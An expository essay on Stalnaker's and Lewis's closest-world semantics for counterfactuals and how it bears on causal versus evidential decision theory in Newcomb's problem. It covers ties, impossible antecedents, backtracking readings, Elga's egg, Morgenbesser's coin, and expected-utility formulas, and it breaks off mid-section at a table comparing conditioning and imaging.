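# Closest-world semantics for counterfactuals in decision theory: Stalnaker, Lewis and the problem of impossible suppositions

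## Stating when a counterfactual is true

Someone deciding whether to ask her boss for a raise tries to work out what would happen if she asked and if she didn't. Her answers have the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". Philosophers call a sentence of this form a counterfactual and write it A □→ C, where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. The name is slightly misleading because the antecedent may turn out to be true, as it would if she did ask for the raise.

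Most work on the meaning of these sentences starts from Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) and David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973). Both propose much the same idea, that A □→ C is true if C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. A possible world is a complete and consistent way things could be, and an A-world is one in which A is true. Our own world is a possible world. Lewis thought the others were just as real, a thesis that Stalnaker's *Possible Worlds* puts first on its list of Lewis's views, but the truth rules below can be used without believing it.

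Decision theorists care about these rules because of cases like Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A woman may take an opaque box alone, or take both it and a clear box that holds $1,000. Beforehand, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act that would probably have the best results, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. On this view, she should take both boxes, since the money is already in place and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that gives the best evidence of good results. On this view, she should take the opaque box alone, since people who do so nearly always find the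 million.

CDT relies explicitly on counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) notes that some writers prefer to call it "counterfactual decision theory". So the woman needs to know what would make it true that she would get the million if she took only the opaque box.

### Two simpler rules

The material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic, is true whenever A is false or C is true. Suppose the woman is in fact going to take both boxes. Then "she takes only the opaque box" is false, so every conditional that begins with it is true, both the one that ends "she gets a million" and the one that ends "she gets nothing." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, W. V. Quine pointed out in 1950 that all counterfactuals with false antecedents are true on this reading. An agent compares several acts but will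 perform only one, so she cannot use the material conditional to work out what the others would lead to.

A stricter rule, the strict conditional, requires C to hold in every A-world, but it makes some true counterfactuals false. Zucchi (2022), in *Minimal change conditionals*, considers the claim that Kant would have left the *Critique of Pure Reason* unfinished if he had died in 1778. That looks plainly true, since Kant had not finished the book by then. But there are possible worlds in which he wrote faster, finished early and then died in 1778, so the strict conditional is false. Requiring C to hold in just one A-world would be too weak. In some possible world Marlene Dietrich becomes a nun and Kant never finishes his book, so this rule would wrongly make it true that Kant would never have finished his book if Dietrich had become a nun.

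Perhaps the trouble is only that "every A-world" takes in too many worlds, and one could throw out the strange ones in advance. A pair of sentences from Stalnaker, slightly reworded, shows why no list drawn up in advance will do:

- If she struck this match, it would light.
- If she soaked this match in water overnight and then struck it, it would light.

"If she struck the match, it would light" can be true while "If she soaked the match and struck it, it would light" is false. A single fixed set of relevant worlds cannot give this result. For the first sentence to be true, the match must light in every world in the set in which she strikes it. Those worlds include any in which she soaks the match and strikes it, so the second sentence would also be true, trivially so if the set contains no such worlds. The set of relevant worlds must therefore change with the antecedent.

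A very small model shows how it can. Suppose there are just three worlds, and suppose they stand in this order of closeness to the actual world, w₀:

| World | Closeness to w₀ | She soaks it | She strikes it | It lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₀ | the actual world | no | no | no |
| w₁ | next closest | no | yes | yes |
| w₂ | farthest | yes | yes | no |

The closest world in which she strikes the match is w₁, where it lights, so "If she struck the match, it would light" is true. The closest world in which she soaks the match and strikes it is w₂, where it does not light, so "If she soaked the match and struck it, it would light" is false. Both verdicts use the same ranking of worlds. The model also shows that counterfactuals cannot always be chained. If she soaked the match and struck it, she would strike it, and if she struck it, it would light, yet it is false that if she soaked it and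 struck it, it would light. Someone who plans by reasoning "if I did this, that would happen, and if that happened..." can therefore reach a false conclusion even when each step is true.

The strict conditional still has defenders. They point out that the match sentences sound worse in reverse order. Someone who has just said that the match would not light if she soaked it and struck it can hardly add that it would light if she struck it. Kai von Fintel (2001) and Anthony Gillies (2007) explain this by proposing that the set of relevant worlds grows as people bring up new possibilities. On their account, the two sentences sound compatible in one order only because the set changed between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute is still active. But the strict view has a problem that matters for choice. When asked how likely it is that a fair coin would land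 heads if someone tossed it, people answer 50%. On the strict view the answer should be 0%, because tossing a coin certainly does not necessitate heads. Some versions of the view also use similarity to decide which worlds to add to the set, so they still rely on closeness.

### Stalnaker's rule

Stalnaker came to his rule by asking how a person decides whether to believe a conditional. Extending a suggestion from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he proposed that the person hypothetically adds the antecedent to their beliefs, makes whatever changes are needed to keep those beliefs consistent, and then checks whether they also believe the consequent. This is a test for belief, and its result depends on what the person already believes. To get a condition for truth, Stalnaker replaced the adjusted beliefs with a possible world that makes the antecedent true but otherwise differs as little as possible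 from the actual world.

Formally, he used a selection function, f, which takes an antecedent A and a base world α and returns a single world, f(A, α). The counterfactual is true in α if C is true in f(A, α), and false in α if C is false in f(A, α). The function has to satisfy four conditions:

1. A is true in f(A, α).
2. f(A, α) is the absurd world, λ, only if A is true in no world that is possible relative to α.
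3. If A is true in α, then f(A, α) = α.
4. If B is true in f(B′, α) and B′ is true in f(B, α), then f(B, α) = f(B′, α).

Condition 1 makes "if snow were white, snow would be white" true, as it should be. Condition 3 reflects the idea that no world is more like α than α itself. Condition 4 keeps the choices consistent with one another. In the match model, the world selected for "she strikes it" is one in which the match lights, and the world selected for "it lights" is one in which she strikes it. Condition 4 therefore requires these to be the same world, and both are w₁. Together, conditions 3 and 4 order all the worlds the function selects for α in a single line, with α first.

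The absurd world λ in condition 2 is a "world" in which every contradiction, and therefore everything else, is true. No ordinary world is possible relative to λ, and λ is not possible relative to any ordinary world. Stalnaker added it to give the function a value when A is impossible. If A is true in no possible world, condition 1 forces the function to return λ, because A is true only there. Condition 2 excludes λ in all other cases, since otherwise a consistent supposition could lead to the conclusion that B and not-B. Zucchi gets the same result without the absurd world, by leaving f undefined for impossible antecedents and stipulating that the conditional is then true.

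Condition 3 makes A □→ C automatically true whenever A and C are both true, a consequence that some people dislike. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. Then it was true that if somebody tossed it, it would land heads, which sounds odd because the result was luck. On the other hand, if a friend says "if you bet on heads, you would win" and you then bet and win, the friend seems entitled to say "I was right". Stalnaker and Lewis both accepted the consequence and attributed the oddity to what speakers usually convey by choosing a counterfactual, beyond what the sentence strictly means.

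Stalnaker gives an example close to the case of the woman who wants more money. He wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The world he is wondering about has the same history as ours up to yesterday and the same boss, with the same habits and dispositions. He doesn't know everything about that world because he doesn't know everything about the boss, but he can learn more by asking the boss's secretary what mood the boss was in. Evidence from our world can therefore bear on a question about another one, so an agent can do better than guess.

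Many selection functions satisfy the four conditions. Stalnaker assigned the question of which one is right on a given occasion to pragmatics, the study of how context settles what a sentence expresses, and he said little more about it in his 1968 paper. The problem of how to weigh similarities is large enough to need separate treatment.

### Lewis's rule

Lewis opened his book *Counterfactuals* with the claim that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. He explained, as quoted in Arregui's *Counterfactuals* (2025), that in any possible state of affairs in which kangaroos have no tails, and which resembles ours as much as their having no tails permits, they topple over. By saying "any", Lewis allowed for several such worlds, whereas Stalnaker had considered only one.

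In place of a selection function he used a similarity ordering, a ranking of worlds by how close they are overall to a given world, with ties allowed. The exact rule is that A □→ C is true if and only if either

- there is no A-world, or
- some world in which A and C are both true is closer than any world in which A is true and C is false.

Stalnaker and Lewis considered only worlds "accessible" from the base world, meaning possible relative to it, but this restriction does not affect the examples here. In the match model, she strikes the match and it lights in w₁, which is closer to the base world than w₂, the only world in which she strikes it and it does not light. So the first match sentence is true. The second is false because there is no world in which she soaks the match, strikes it and sees it light.

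The two rules agree whenever there is exactly one closest A-world. Lewis later wrote in *Ordering Semantics* (1981) that the ordering depends on facts about the world, known or unknown, and that linguistic practice and context determine how it depends on them. This applies equally to both rules. A counterfactual can therefore be true without anybody being in a position to know it, and people making decisions are usually in this situation.

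### Ties

Georges Bizet was French and Giuseppe Verdi was Italian. Consider:

- If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet would be Italian.
- If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet would not be Italian.

The example goes back to Quine, who wondered, in a passage that Rieger quotes, whether a coherent theory of such conditionals was possible. A world where both composers are French and a world where both are Italian seem equally close to ours. If they tie, both sentences are false on Lewis's rule, because no world with an Italian Bizet is closer than every compatriot-world without one, or vice versa. It is still true that if they were compatriots, they would both be French or both be Italian, which seems a sensible verdict.

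Stalnaker's function selects a single closest world where A is true, and either C or not-C is true at that world. His rule therefore validates conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either "if A, would C" or "if A, would not C" is true. Lewis rejected the principle because of cases like that of Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and Lewis thought these possibilities could be equally close to the actual world. In that case, he held, neither "if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" nor "if they had been compatriots, Bizet would not have been Italian" is true.

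In later work Stalnaker replied that neither the facts nor the way people speak settles which of the tied worlds the function should select, so several selection functions are equally admissible. He borrowed Bas van Fraassen's method of supervaluation, on which a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible choice, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate. "Bizet would be Italian" is true on some choices and false on others, so it is indeterminate, and so is "Bizet would not be Italian". But Bizet is either Italian or not in whichever world the function selects, so the disjunction of the two sentences is true on every choice. Stalnaker thus kept conditional excluded middle without having to claim that there is a fact about which composer would have changed nationality.

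Ordinary speech gives a good deal of support to Stalnaker's treatment of the two Bizet sentences over Lewis's, which calls both false. To deny "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess", people say "If Kennedy were alive today, we *would* be in this mess". They move the negation onto the consequent, which Stalnaker's rule permits when the antecedent is possible and Lewis's does not. Lewis himself admitted that denying both Bizet sentences in one breath sounds like a contradiction, as Mandelkern (2018) points out in *Talking About Worlds*. The linguist James Higginbotham added that "no one would decline if we invited them" seems to mean the same as "everyone would accept if we invited them". Conditional excluded middle explains why, given that everyone invited either accepts or declines.

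Lewis's best argument against conditional excluded middle concerns the word "might". We can naturally say that if the composers were compatriots, Bizet might be Italian, and also that he might not be. Lewis held that "if A, might C" means that "if A, would not C" is false. Together with conditional excluded middle, this makes "if A, might C" equivalent to "if A, would C" whenever A is possible. That is absurd, since it can be true that a coin might land heads if tossed but false that it would, so we must reject one of the two principles. Stalnaker gave up Lewis's account of "might", and suggested that the word usually expresses the speaker's uncertainty about the whole conditional.

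Mandelkern argues that Stalnaker was right about conditional excluded middle, and the argument bears directly on choice. Mark is holding a fair coin and does not toss it. Most people give a probability of one half to "if he had tossed it, it would have landed heads" and a probability close to 1 to "if he had tossed it, it might have landed tails". If the second sentence were the denial of the first, the two probabilities would have to add up to 1, but they add up to about one and a half. The probabilities of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" do add up to 1, even when the coin is biased. For a coin weighted two to one towards heads, people say two thirds and one third. Conditional excluded middle predicts this. On Lewis's rule, if heads-worlds and tails-worlds tie for closest, both sentences are false and should have probability zero.

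This evidence deserves more weight than the evidence from negation, at least for someone making a decision, because she has to assign probabilities to sentences of this kind. But it does not support every part of Stalnaker's reply. If "it would have landed heads" is indeterminate, it is unclear why anyone should give it a probability of exactly one half. Mandelkern grants that John Hawthorne's rival approach, on which one of the two conditionals is true but nobody can tell which, fits these probabilities more easily. The debate over conditional excluded middle remains unresolved. Mandelkern thought in 2018 that the principle was still a minority position, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* lists new arguments on both sides up to 2025. Indeterminate counterfactuals raise a further problem when an agent calculates expected utility.

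### When there is no closest world

Stalnaker's rule also requires that there be a closest A-world whenever A is possible. Lewis called this the limit assumption and gave an example against it. Suppose a printed line that is exactly one inch long were longer than an inch. A world in which it is 1½ inches long seems less like ours than one in which it is 1⅓ inches long, and a world in which it is 1¼ inches long seems closer still. If every such difference counts, then for each world in which the line is longer than an inch there is a closer one, so none is closest.

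Lewis framed his rule to cope with this. On his rule, a counterfactual is true if some world with A and C is closer than any world with A and without C. This condition doesn't refer to "the closest A-worlds", so it applies even when the sequence has no end. For instance, his rule makes it true that if the line were longer than an inch, it would be shorter than 1½ inches, since the world with the 1⅓-inch line is closer than any world in which the line is 1½ inches or more.

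By the same reasoning, the line would be shorter than 1⅓ inches, shorter than 1¼ inches, and so on for every length greater than an inch. The rule makes all of these counterfactuals true, but a line longer than an inch cannot be shorter than every length greater than an inch. So if the line were longer than an inch, infinitely many things would each be true of it that could not all be true at once. John Pollock and Hans Herzberger pressed this serious objection in the 1970s. Stalnaker answered the original example by saying that in most contexts such tiny differences do not count towards similarity, and that where every difference in length does matter, "if the line were more than an inch long" is an inappropriate thing to suppose.

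For most decisions, it matters little whether every possible supposition A has a closest A-world, because a model with finitely many worlds always has at least one if it has any A-worlds. Newcomb's problem, for example, needs only a few worlds, which differ in whether the agent takes one box or two and whether the opaque box is full or empty. Ties, in which several A-worlds are equally close, are a bigger problem in practice.

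### Impossible antecedents

Both rules make a counterfactual true whenever its antecedent could not be true. Philosophers call such counterfactuals counterpossibles. On Lewis's rule they are true by the first clause, since there is no A-world. On Stalnaker's they are true because the function returns the absurd world, where everything is true. For example, Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. On both rules, it is true that if he had done it, he would have been a famous mathematician, and also true that if he had done it, he would have eliminated world hunger.

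Under closest-world semantics, two counterfactuals with the same impossible supposition can both be true even if their conclusions are opposite. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* begins with an example: if whales were fish, they would behave differently from the way they do, and if whales were fish, they would behave no differently. If whales are mammals by nature and could not have been fish, both claims are true, although they appear to conflict.

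Lewis knew it sounded odd to count every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent (a counterpossible) as true, but he gave several reasons for accepting it. One was that people faced with a supposition they cannot seriously entertain may shrug and say that if *that* were so, anything you like would be true. Another was that A □→ C ought surely to be true whenever A logically implies C, and in standard logic a contradiction implies everything. Stalnaker built a more general form of this principle into his axioms: if it is necessary that either A is false or C is true, then A □→ C. If A is impossible, it is necessarily false, so the condition holds for every C. Anyone who holds that some counterpossibles are false has to reject this axiom.

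Lewis also considered mathematicians, who seem to assert counterpossibles in earnest. Someone proving that there is no largest prime may say that if there were a largest prime p, then p! + 1 (the product of the whole numbers up to p, plus one) would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. She may add that it would not be prime, because it is larger than p. She needs both sentences for her proof, and Lewis's rule makes both true. It also makes it true that if there were a largest prime, pigs would fly, which no mathematician wants to say. Lewis replied that a theory has to make true what people want to assert, but need not make false everything they don't want to assert. As far as he could see, nobody wanted to assert the *negation* of the sentence about pigs either.

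That last step is the weakest. Many people would say the sentence about Hobbes and world hunger is false. Timothy Williamson, who defends the orthodox view, accepts that some counterpossibles look false, but he attributes this to a rule of thumb for judging counterfactuals that usually works and fails in these cases. Lewis did not consider his own reasons decisive, and he described an alternative conditional that makes every "would" counterfactual with an impossible antecedent false.

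Treating every counterfactual with an impossible supposition as false, rather than true, would not help an agent choose between acts. She uses counterfactuals to tell her options apart, and under either rule "she would get the million" and "she would get nothing" have the same truth value when the supposition is impossible. Ordinary choices don't raise this problem, since a person can suppose without contradiction that she takes one box or that she takes two. It arises in functional decision theory, which requires the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output other than its actual one.

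## Deciding which worlds count as closest

The truth rules evaluate an act at the closest worlds in which the agent performs it, but they don't specify what makes one world closer than another. Kit Fine showed why this matters in a 1975 review of Lewis's book. He considered the claim that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. This claim is true, or can at least be imagined to be. But our world has had no nuclear holocaust, so a world in which Nixon presses the button and the signal fails is much more like ours than one in which the missiles launch. Lewis's rule therefore seems to make the claim false. An agent who judged closeness in this way would conclude that almost any drastic act would have no major effect.

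### Lewis's four weights

Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, agreed that Fine's counterfactual is true but denied that his own rule makes it false. He argued that people's offhand judgments of how alike two worlds are do not settle which worlds count as closest. It can be true both that the world would be very different if Nixon had pressed the button and that it would not be very different if he had pressed it and the signal had failed. If offhand resemblance fixed the ranking, the closest button-pressing worlds would be ones where the signal fails, and the first of these counterfactuals would be false.

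Lewis started from counterfactuals that people accept and looked for a ranking of worlds that makes them true. A ranking chosen this way can look rigged, but it also has consequences for other counterfactuals, so it can still fail if it makes the wrong ones true.

He assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, in the sense that two worlds that obey them perfectly are exactly alike either always or never. Any world in which Nixon presses the button must then either break our laws somewhere or differ from ours at every moment of its history. Lewis called a breach of our laws in another world a "miracle". It does not break that world's own laws, since nothing could. He compared four main candidates:

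| World | Breaches of our laws | Exact match with our world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late miracle | One small one: a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain | Until shortly before he presses the button | Holocaust |
| No miracle | None | Never | Past and future both differ, perhaps greatly |
| Second miracle | Two small ones: the neurons fire, and later the signal vanishes | Until shortly before he presses the button | No holocaust, but many traces of what he did |
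| Cover-up | A small one, then a huge one that removes every trace | Always, except for a short time around the button-pressing | No holocaust and no traces |

The late-miracle world has to be the closest, because what happens there is what we think would have happened. Lewis found that it wins if these considerations count, in decreasing order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread, varied breaches of law.
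2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local, simple breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate match, even in matters that concern us greatly.

The no-miracle world is not the closest because it never matches ours exactly, and a long stretch of exact match matters more than avoiding a small miracle. The second-miracle world avoids the holocaust, but Nixon's fingerprints are still on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and light carrying the image of his finger is on its way into space. The extra miracle therefore produces only approximate match, which counts for almost nothing. The cover-up world matches ours exactly for the whole of the later future, but this requires one miracle to remove the fingerprints, another to change Nixon's memories, another to rearrange the magnetic grains on the tape, and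 so on. Together these miracles amount to the worst kind of violation of natural law.

### Why the past stays the same

Lewis considered a simpler rule that gives the same verdict. It keeps the actual past until shortly before the supposed event, makes the smallest change that lets the event happen, and then runs the laws forward. He thought this worked very well in ordinary cases. But it cannot handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which is not about any particular time, and it rules out time travel and precognition by definition, which Lewis thought a theory of "if" should not do.

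None of the four weights is defined in terms of earlier or later. The difference between past and future arises because events in worlds like ours leave many scattered traces. A change in a few neurons is enough to make a world depart from our history, but bringing it back would require erasing every trace. Lewis thought that many separate collections of traces would each be enough, given the laws, to establish that the event had happened, so a returning world would have to break the lawful connection between each collection and the event. He accepted that this might not hold in every possible world. In a world containing a single atom, returning would be no harder than departing, and the future would not depend on the present in any way that the past did not.

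### The two readings

People sometimes let the past vary when they evaluate a counterfactual, as in an example Lewis borrowed from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel. So if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help him.

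Lewis thought each conclusion is right in a suitable context. On what he called the standard reading, the quarrel still took place and Jim has somehow overcome his pride. On the backtracking reading, the past would have been different if the present were different. Speakers often signal this reading with "would have to have been". They slip back to the standard reading once the argument that prompted the backtracking is over. The four weights describe only the standard reading. *Backtracking Counterfactuals Revisited* (Khoo 2018) proposes that counterfactuals are about a range of possible histories that context restricts.

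In Newcomb's problem, the two readings recommend different acts. On the standard reading, the closest world in which the woman makes the other choice departs from ours through a small miracle in her brain shortly before she reaches out, so the prediction and the money stay as they are. On the backtracking reading, a different choice would have to have come from a different state of mind, which the predictor would have detected. If we suppose that he would have been right either way, her prospects are as follows:

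| Reading | If she took only the opaque box | If she took both |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, box in fact full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Standard, box in fact empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Backtracking | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better in both of the standard rows, but on the backtracking reading taking one box is better by $999,000. Horgan (1981) used this reading to defend taking one box in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*. On the standard reading, the prediction stays the same whatever she does, so either "if I took one box, he would have predicted it" or "if I took both, he would have predicted it" is false, even if the predictor never makes a mistake. Some people find this consequence hard to accept, and *Two-boxing is irrational* calls it dubious as a claim about English, in which people can often give such sentences a backtracking reading.

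English allows both readings, so the meaning of "would" does not settle which one the woman should use. Lewis's reasons for calling one of them standard do not settle it either. He pointed out that speakers usually use it, which is a fact about conversation. He also cited Jonathan Bennett's observation that if the past could vary freely, we would know far too little to tell which counterfactuals were true. That is a good reason in most of life, but here she knows how reliable the predictor is. A causal decision theorist will say that she should use the standard reading because she cannot influence a prediction made yesterday, but this is a view about rational choice that one-boxers reject.

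One case makes the backtracking reading look like a bad guide to action. Someone at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement can truly say that she would jump only if somebody had put up a safety net, so she would survive if she jumped. This gives her no reason to jump. A one-boxer can reply that the woman at the window can see there is no net, whereas the woman in Newcomb's problem cannot see into the opaque box. Horgan later made something like this difference central to his argument. According to the blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025), he came to argue from "act-independent knowledge", meaning knowledge that does not depend on evidence about which act the chooser will perform, and no longer needed counterfactuals. He supposed that the chooser knows in this way that the prediction will very probably be right, so she may disregard the outcomes in which it is wrong. He could not show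 that she *must* disregard them, and he ended by calling Newcomb's problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between principles that are each part of being rational.

Not everyone agrees that so much depends on the reading. John Martin Fischer claims that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still argue that two boxes are better whatever the opaque box contains. Carlson (1998) argues in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem* that this defence fails.

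### Gretta's egg

Lewis's explanation of why the past stays the same depends on the claim that no small miracle could bring a world with a different past into exact match with ours. Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001) argues that this claim is false. At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. Elga looks for the closest world in which she does not crack it. Lewis would choose a world in which a few neurons fire differently just before 8:00 and she puts the egg back in the fridge. Elga constructs a rival:

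1. Take the complete state of our world at 8:05 and run the laws backwards. The egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell, which closes around it.
2. This requires extraordinarily precise coordination. Of all the arrangements of particles that would look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a minute proportion lead, when run backwards, to an egg jumping into its shell.
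3. So shift a few molecules in the pan at 8:05. They knock their neighbours off course, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form. Run backwards, the egg now just sits in the pan, cools and eventually rots.
4. Now read the whole history forwards. Long ago a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan. It gradually became fresher and warmer until, at 8:05, it was a freshly cooked egg. A tiny miracle then moved a few molecules, and from that moment the world matches ours exactly.

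Gretta never cracked an egg in this world, yet she remembers doing so, and a neighbour's videotape shows her doing it. Lewis had assumed that it would take a miracle to produce all this false evidence. In Elga's world the evidence forms through extremely unlikely processes, without any further breach of the laws of nature.

This world and Lewis's preferred world each contain one small miracle. This world matches ours exactly at all times after 8:05, while Lewis's matches ours exactly at all times until just before 8:00. Since the weights do not favour the past over the future, they give no reason to prefer Lewis's world. He therefore cannot say that if Gretta had not cracked the egg, there would have been no fried egg in the pan at 8:05.

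Lewis had already suggested a way out in the 1980s, in reply to Bennett, who had described worlds that share our laws and that another world could come to match after a small miracle. Lewis replied that such worlds lack asymmetries in time that ours has. He also suggested, as Dohrn reports in *Should special science laws be written into the semantics of counterfactuals?* (2019), that "counter-entropic funnybusiness", such as an egg un-rotting, should make a world less similar to ours. In *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011), Dunn develops this idea by counting breaches of higher-level scientific laws in the ranking, including the second law of thermodynamics, which says that entropy tends to increase. Elga's world then no longer ranks as closest. But Dunn also gives up Lewis's claim about traces. A small piece of an expanding wave does not by itself guarantee that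 the wave came from a single point, because that piece of space might have looked the same with no wave around it. Dohrn thinks that adding higher-level laws fails too, though the attempt helps to show the limits of Elga's example.

Pruss (2003), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, accepts Elga's counterexample but regards it as a special case, since it supposes that an event did *not* happen. In his own counterexample, Nixon pressed the button, and a thousand independent Soviet devices on the cable each detected the signal and cut it off. Surely, if none of the devices had activated, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet stopping a thousand devices would take a widespread miracle, whereas stopping one neuron in Nixon's brain would have kept him from pressing the button, so no device would have activated and there would have been no holocaust. Lewis's weights favour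 the world where the neuron is stopped, and so make the counterfactual false.

These objections weaken Lewis's explanation of time's direction more than they weaken the standard reading. A person choosing between acts is supposing something about a particular time, usually in a case without time travel. Lewis conceded that the simpler rule, which keeps the past fixed by stipulation, works well for such cases, so she can still use it. But she loses an independent reason for keeping the past fixed, which one-boxers were already asking her to provide.

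### Morgenbesser's coin

Another test involves events that happen after the act. In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein describes a machine that settles a coin toss by firing a photon at two slits, so that nothing beforehand determines the result. Lucky bets on tails. Susan, who is not influenced by his bet, presses the machine's button, and the coin lands heads. Most people say that if Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won.

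To get this answer, the ranking must place worlds where the coin still lands heads closer to ours than worlds where it lands tails. But once Lucky bets differently, the world no longer matches ours exactly, so the coin's landing heads in both can count only as approximate match. If approximate match has no weight, heads-worlds and tails-worlds tie, and it is false that Lucky would have won. Lewis knew of the case, which comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. He admitted that it seemed to require giving approximate match some weight, while other cases seemed to require giving it none, and said he would like to know why.

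Giving a little weight to similarity in particular facts does not settle what would have happened if Lucky, who bet on tails and lost, had bet on heads. A world where the coin still lands heads matches the actual result of the toss, while a world where it lands tails matches the fact that Lucky loses. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that either fact could have the wider consequences. Schaffer, Bennett and Dorothy Edgington therefore proposed counting only facts that are causally independent of the supposed change. Lucky's loss depends on his bet, so only the result of the toss counts, and he would have won.

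This repair is a serious problem for Lewis, because it explains counterfactuals in terms of causation, and he wanted to use counterfactuals to explain causation. It is less of a problem for a causal decision theorist, since her theory already refers to what an act cannot influence, though she could no longer use counterfactuals to explain what influence is.

Loewenstein suggests a simpler reply for Lewis, which is to accept that Lucky might have lost. If we go back to the moment when he changes his bet and let events run on from there, nothing guarantees that the coin will land heads, even though his bet doesn't affect it. She suggests that we think otherwise because we rarely deal with truly random processes. If a basketball player makes a shot that was 99.9% certain to go in, it almost certainly would still have gone in had some irrelevant detail been different. We then reason the same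 way about a coin that had only a one-half chance of landing heads. This explanation of the intuition seems reasonable, but Lewis would still be contradicting what nearly everyone says about the bet.

### Keeping the laws

Lewis's small miracles also raise a problem. If the laws are deterministic, the laws and the remote past together fix everything anybody does. So if you had blinked once more a moment ago, either the laws would have failed somewhere or the remote past would have been different. Lewis accepted that the laws would have failed, but Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, holds instead that the remote past would not have been exactly the same.

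Lewis rejected worlds without miracles because small differences tend to grow, so a lawful world in which Nixon presses the button might have a very different history from ours. Dorr answers that in our best deterministic theories, small enough differences at the start stay small for as long as we like, provided the past is finite. In some lawful worlds that stay extremely close to ours until just before the choice, tiny differences can then grow fast enough to make neurons fire in a different pattern. The past would have differed only microscopically, and everything we ordinarily say about it would still be true.

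Some suppositions require the past to differ long before the supposed event. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday, its path would probably have had to differ for weeks or years beforehand. Dorr suggests we can still hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth, including what astronomers saw.

Dorr's main argument against miracles concerns Frank, a philosopher who has spent his career defending a law that is in fact true and deterministic. On Lewis's view, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception, so Frank would have spent his whole career defending a mistake. That is very hard to believe. A defender of Lewis could say that mentioning Frank's career creates an unusual context in which we hold the laws fixed, but Dorr replies that the claim sounds just as false to people who don't know what Frank works on. The defender could also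 object that if the remote past depends on what we do now, we can cause things in the past. But Lewis's miracles happen shortly before the act, so he too must allow that the past depends somewhat on the present without calling this causation.

Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, tries to avoid the choice with a theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. The blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* disputes this solution. Whether we follow Lewis or Dorr makes little difference to Newcomb's problem. A microscopic change in the remote past need not alter yesterday's prediction or move a million dollars, so the woman still does better by taking two boxes on either account. Which account we follow matters when an agent cares whether a law of nature is true, as Frank does, or has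 bet on it.

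## Computing expected utility from counterfactuals

Even an agent who has settled which worlds count as closest seldom knows which counterfactuals are true. The woman in Newcomb's problem would get the million by taking only the opaque box if that box is full, but she cannot see whether it is. In a letter to Lewis in 1972, Stalnaker suggested that an agent should weigh each outcome by the probability that it would result from her act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this idea and made it public in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. On their rule, the expected utility of an act A is

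U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, P is the agent's probability, and V(O) is how much she values O. She should choose an act with the highest total.

### Newcomb's problem

Let p be the probability she gives to the opaque box being full. On the standard reading of counterfactuals, "if I took only the opaque box, I would get $1,000,000" is true exactly when the box is full, so it has probability p. So does "if I took both, I would get $1,001,000". If she values outcomes at their worth in dollars:

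- U(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so she doesn't need to know how likely it is that the box is full.

EDT replaces P(A □→ O) with the conditional probability P(O | A), the probability of the outcome given that she performs the act. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so the totals are:

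- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Gibbard and Harper thought the figures $990,000 and $11,000 measure only how welcome the news of each act would be. But a one-boxer can get the same figures from their formula by giving its counterfactuals a backtracking reading.

### Conditioning and imaging

It would be convenient if the probability of "if A, would C" were always the conditional probability of C given A. Lewis proved in 1976 that no conditional can have this property in general, except for agents who never give positive probability to more than two incompatible possibilities. A model with three worlds shows how the two probabilities come apart. Suppose that w₁ is the closest A-world to w₃:

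| World | Is A true? | Probability | After conditioning on A | After imaging on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| w₂ | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| w₃ | no | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

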